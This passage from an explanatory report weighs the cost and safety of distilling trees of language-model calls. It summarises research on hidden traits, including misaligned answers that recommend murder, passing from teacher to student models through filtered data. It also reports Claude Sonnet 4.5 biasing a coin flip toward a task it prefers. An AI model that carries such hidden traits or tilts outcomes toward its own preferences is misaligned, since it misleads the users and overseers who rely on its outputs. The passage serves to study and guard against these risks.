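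OpenAI discounts eligible requests by 30% if they can wait up to two hours and by 40% if they can wait up to eight. With those delays at every stage, the parallel tree could take 22 or 88 hours. The discount suits a chain much less well, because 1,000 steps that take under three hours at ten seconds each could take 333 days with eight-hour waits.

### Replacing a subtree with one call

Distillation saves money by not running the lower levels again for every new question. At first, a step consults ten copies of the untrained predictor, so each answer takes eleven calls. A developer collects many such answers and trains a model to give them in one call. In the next round, a step consults ten copies of that model, so eleven calls replace 111. After four rounds of training, one call to the latest model replaces a subtree of 11,111 calls. A step that consults ten copies of this model takes eleven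 calls, or about 35 cents, instead of the full tree's 111,111 calls.

If each round needs 20,000 training examples at eleven calls each, four rounds take 880,000 calls and cost about $28,000, not counting the training itself. Running the full tree would be much cheaper for a single question, but distillation pays for itself at about the eighth question, or much sooner if the tree is deeper. Replacing the nine-level tree in the table would take eight rounds and about $56,000 in examples, while running that tree once costs $36 million.

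Users might not be able to train their preferred model. OpenAI no longer accepts new users for its fine-tuning service, which lets customers train its models further. Most people would therefore have to distil the tree into an openly available model.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested distillation on a small scale in 2018, when language models were far too weak to play the part of a person. Their system ran four processes at the same time:

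1. The expert, H, answers some questions with help from the model X, and the system records every sub-question and reply.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to predict the answers that H′ and X produced together.

H′ had to keep learning throughout, because X's replies kept changing as it improved.

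The hand-written procedure that stood in for H could also send a few basic queries, such as whether two points were neighbours, and get the right answer immediately. X received all the facts of each problem as input, but the procedure got information about them only through the answers to its questions.

| Task | How the procedure split it | Times the system consulted the procedure |
|---|---|---|
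| Find where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle | Follow it for half the repetitions, then for the other half | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined in terms of others | Look up the definition, then find the values it uses | 6,000 |
| Find the label shared by a group of connected points | Move to a point on the way to the labelled one and ask again | 20,000 |
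| Add up the values of all entries that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the route, then the distance from there | 24,000 |

The researchers started with problems of size 8 and made them harder whenever X reached 85% accuracy, up to size 64. X learned to solve the full-sized problems. Training it this way took about twice as much compute per question as training directly on correct answers. The difference was this small partly because X trained on each answer about ten times.

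X was always less accurate than the assisted system it imitated. The assisted system's accuracy also fell slightly with each extra level, because it needed several correct replies from X to produce one correct answer. X still learned the tasks, but they had exact answers and a reliable procedure for splitting them. The experiment shows that the training loop can work when somebody already knows a good decomposition.

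Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications, developers would use the assisted person's answers to build a reward and then train X to maximise it. Such training would depart further from prediction than the imitation they tested.

### What the distilled model leaves out

Once a model has learned to give the car's yearly cost directly, a user can still ask for the figures behind it, but the model may produce them only after it has computed the total. Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training".

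The distilled model can also learn shortcuts that fail on new questions. Suppose all the training examples concern petrol cars, and age and mileage predict their yearly cost very well. A model that relies on those two facts will reproduce the tree's answers almost perfectly. Now suppose a family asks about an electric car with a rented battery. In the tree, someone listing the car's costs could notice the rent and ask how much it is. The distilled model may leave the rent out. Christiano and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They say the training questions must cover both the questions users care about and every kind of sub-question that will come up in the process.

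A plain predictor can also answer a strange question badly, but the user has at least asked it what a certain kind of person would write. A distilled model is a policy trained on answers that an AI wrote, and there may be no person whose behaviour determines its answer to the next question. A malign answer can do more lasting damage once it enters the training data. The distilled model's safety also depends on the assumption that a model trained on a safe process will itself be safe, whereas an undistilled chain doesn't need this assumption.

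### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Checking every training answer might not be enough to protect that premise. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) describe what they call subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers and trained a "student" on 10,000 of the results. The student started as a copy of the same model without the instruction. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

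Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure computer code, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated subjects, and had it generate numbers as training data for a student. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic test, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers discarded the 56% of solutions that had wrong answers or that another model did not rate harmless. The student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder.

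The teacher and student had to start from the same model, or from models that behaved alike. Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher begins as a copy of the student and takes one small training step toward some goal. If the student then takes a small step toward imitating the teacher, on any data, it will almost always move toward the teacher's goal as well. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this change will be large enough to notice.

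A distilled chain could easily meet these conditions. The owl-loving teacher got its trait from a prompt, much as conditioning determines which person a predictor in a chain predicts, and developers would naturally train the student from a copy of that predictor. If a careful planner wrote the steps, some of that care might pass to the student along with the answers, and so might a hostile author's traits. But in these experiments the misaligned teacher wrote all the training data, so they don't show what would happen if only one answer in 200 had a hostile author.

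Rewording the answers may not help. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher model's preferences passed to a student through faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences, even when the sentences contradicted the preference. Testing the student for the teacher's known faults is not enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had.

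The effect may be fragile, though. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied it mainly in two small open models. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. A setting called the rank controls how many are added. The effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One model named the wolf as its favourite animal 50% of the time when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but only 13% of the time with no opening instruction.

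These results make subliminal learning look less like an unavoidable side effect of distillation. They don't settle the matter, because Nief and colleagues tested harmless preferences such as animals, trees and bands. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. A distilled chain would also normally use the same opening text in training and in use, and the effect was strongest under that condition. Training the whole model, or using a student built from a different base model, seems a sensible precaution.

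### Does fine-tuning only condition the predictor?

Distillation would be less of a break with the chain if fine-tuning were just another way to condition a predictor. Marks and colleagues describe this hypothesis. Before training, the predictor considers many possible authors. Each training example, with prompt *x* and response *y*, makes the authors who would have written *y* more likely. After *n* examples,

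P(author | examples) ∝ P(author) × P(*y*₁ | *x*₁, author) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*ₙ, author)

If the hypothesis is right, the distilled model still predicts an author, and the remaining problem is to make that author a benign human. Training could make this harder because it combines faint signs of AI authorship from unrelated questions. In a chain, these signs never add up because each call starts afresh. Suppose an AI is 0.1% more likely than a person to write each answer, because the answer is slightly too good for anyone to have written so quickly. If these signs are independent, 20,000 answers multiply the odds of an AI author by about 480 million. A starting probability of 0.0001 then becomes odds of 48,000 to 1 in favour of an AI.

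There is good evidence that fine-tuning can work roughly this way. Training a model to write insecure code makes it more likely to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this as an inference about character, since people who slip security flaws into someone's code are more often malicious. The effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) likewise finds that how far a trained behaviour spreads depends on which character the training prompts bring out.

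Studies of models' internals support the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues cite work in which the same internal patterns controlled traits such as flattery, whether those traits came from a prompt or from training. Another study found that a pattern behind this kind of misbehaviour was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in its original training text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that pre-trained models represent emotions as well as their assistant versions do, so the later training didn't have to create those representations.

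But fine-tuning also does things that conditioning shouldn't. When Cloud and colleagues put the number lists in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, the model's preferences didn't change. If the lists were evidence about the model that generated them, reading them should have had some effect. The model reading them might be bad at using that kind of evidence in a prompt, but training and prompting would still not be interchangeable.

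The rank mattered a great deal for subliminal learning, even though the formula contains only the examples, which implies that the training method shouldn't matter either. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments on five models. An unsafe character spread further beyond the training situations when researchers trained only a network's early layers, which process the text first, than when they trained only later layers.

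Marks and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the assistant likes and one it dislikes. In one version of the experiment, the model made the coin land on the preferred task's side 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. The pre-trained model usually gave each side about 50%. A predictor that was only playing the assistant should not bias a coin flip in the user's part of the conversation.

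Marks and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is somewhat too strong. Even if the milder view is right and fine-tuning brings out an existing character, that character may not be a recognisable person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that training assembles an assistant from fragments of many speakers, and warns that the assistant may value things nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues worry that training by reward could start with a prediction of a very helpful agent, then keep its pursuit of goals and discard the rest of its character.

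The hypothesis is more useful as a warning about what distillation might teach a model than as a guarantee of safety. It also suggests a precaution, which is to present each answer in the training text as the summary of a large department's six-month study. The answer's quality would then be less surprising, and weaker evidence that an AI wrote it. Nobody has tested whether this would keep a distilled model closer to human authors.

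### Distilling only part of the tree

Some savings require no training. Many calls begin with the same description of the predicted person, and companies charge much less for text their systems have recently processed. For Astra, OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens of such text instead of $8. If 1,200 of the 1,500 tokens read by each call are the same, the price of the tree falls from $3,556 to about $2,540. Christiano and colleagues similarly had X process each problem once and reuse that work for every question about it, and their training ran about ten times faster.

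A program can also store answers and reuse them when a question comes up again, which makes some tasks far less expensive. The relay puzzle about writing 100 as a sum has 190,569,291 solutions. A tree that followed the players' rule without storing answers would need at least one bottom-level call per solution, costing over $6 million. But the rule leads to only about 10,000 different questions, so storing answers cuts the cost to about $320. Ordinary questions seldom repeat word for word, so a program would have to judge when two of them mean the same thing. Reuse also spreads mistakes, because a wrong answer is repeated wherever its question comes up.

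If storage doesn't save enough, the user can distil only the lowest levels. The table shows what this does to the five-level tree.

| What one call to the trained model replaces | Calls per question | Price | Steps people can still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 111,111 | $3,556 | All of them |
| A person and ten helpers | 11,111 | $356 | The top four levels, and the replies they receive |
| The lowest three levels | 1,111 | $36 | The top three levels, and the replies they receive |
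| Everything below the top | 11 | $0.35 | The top step and its ten replies |
| The whole tree | 1 | $0.03 | None |

The option in the second row looks like the best bargain. It saves 90% of the cost and keeps all the decisions that shape the investigation in readable form. It needs only one round of training, so the model never learns from the answers of an earlier distilled model. One person could plausibly have worked out each training answer in a few hours, so the answers are weak evidence that an AI wrote them. Training data of 20,000 examples costs about $7,000, which the savings cover by the third question.

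Outside facts also enter at the bottom of the tree. A step that phones an insurer gets this year's price, while a model trained on last year's answers may repeat last year's price. It is therefore safer to distil the calculations but not the steps that look things up. Even then, one fault in the model could affect all 10,000 of its replies in the same tree, and voting among them wouldn't correct it.

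A user who distils more than this can compare some of the model's answers with the tree's. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the user needs 299 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If each check runs the full subtree of 11,111 calls, the 299 checks cost about $106,000. A much cheaper check compares the model's answer with what a predicted person concludes after consulting ten copies of the model. This takes eleven calls, so 299 checks cost about $105. It finds inconsistencies in the model's answers, but it can miss any error that the copies share, and it would always pass a wrong answer that is also a fixed point.

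Both kinds of check work best for answers such as prices, where a program can test whether two results match. Two faithfully run trees may produce different transport plans, so the distilled model isn't necessarily at fault when its plan differs from the tree's. Since full trees take a lot of computation, the user should also run a larger share of them on questions unlike the training examples. A single check on the electric car would find the missing battery rent, which a thousand more checks on petrol cars would miss.
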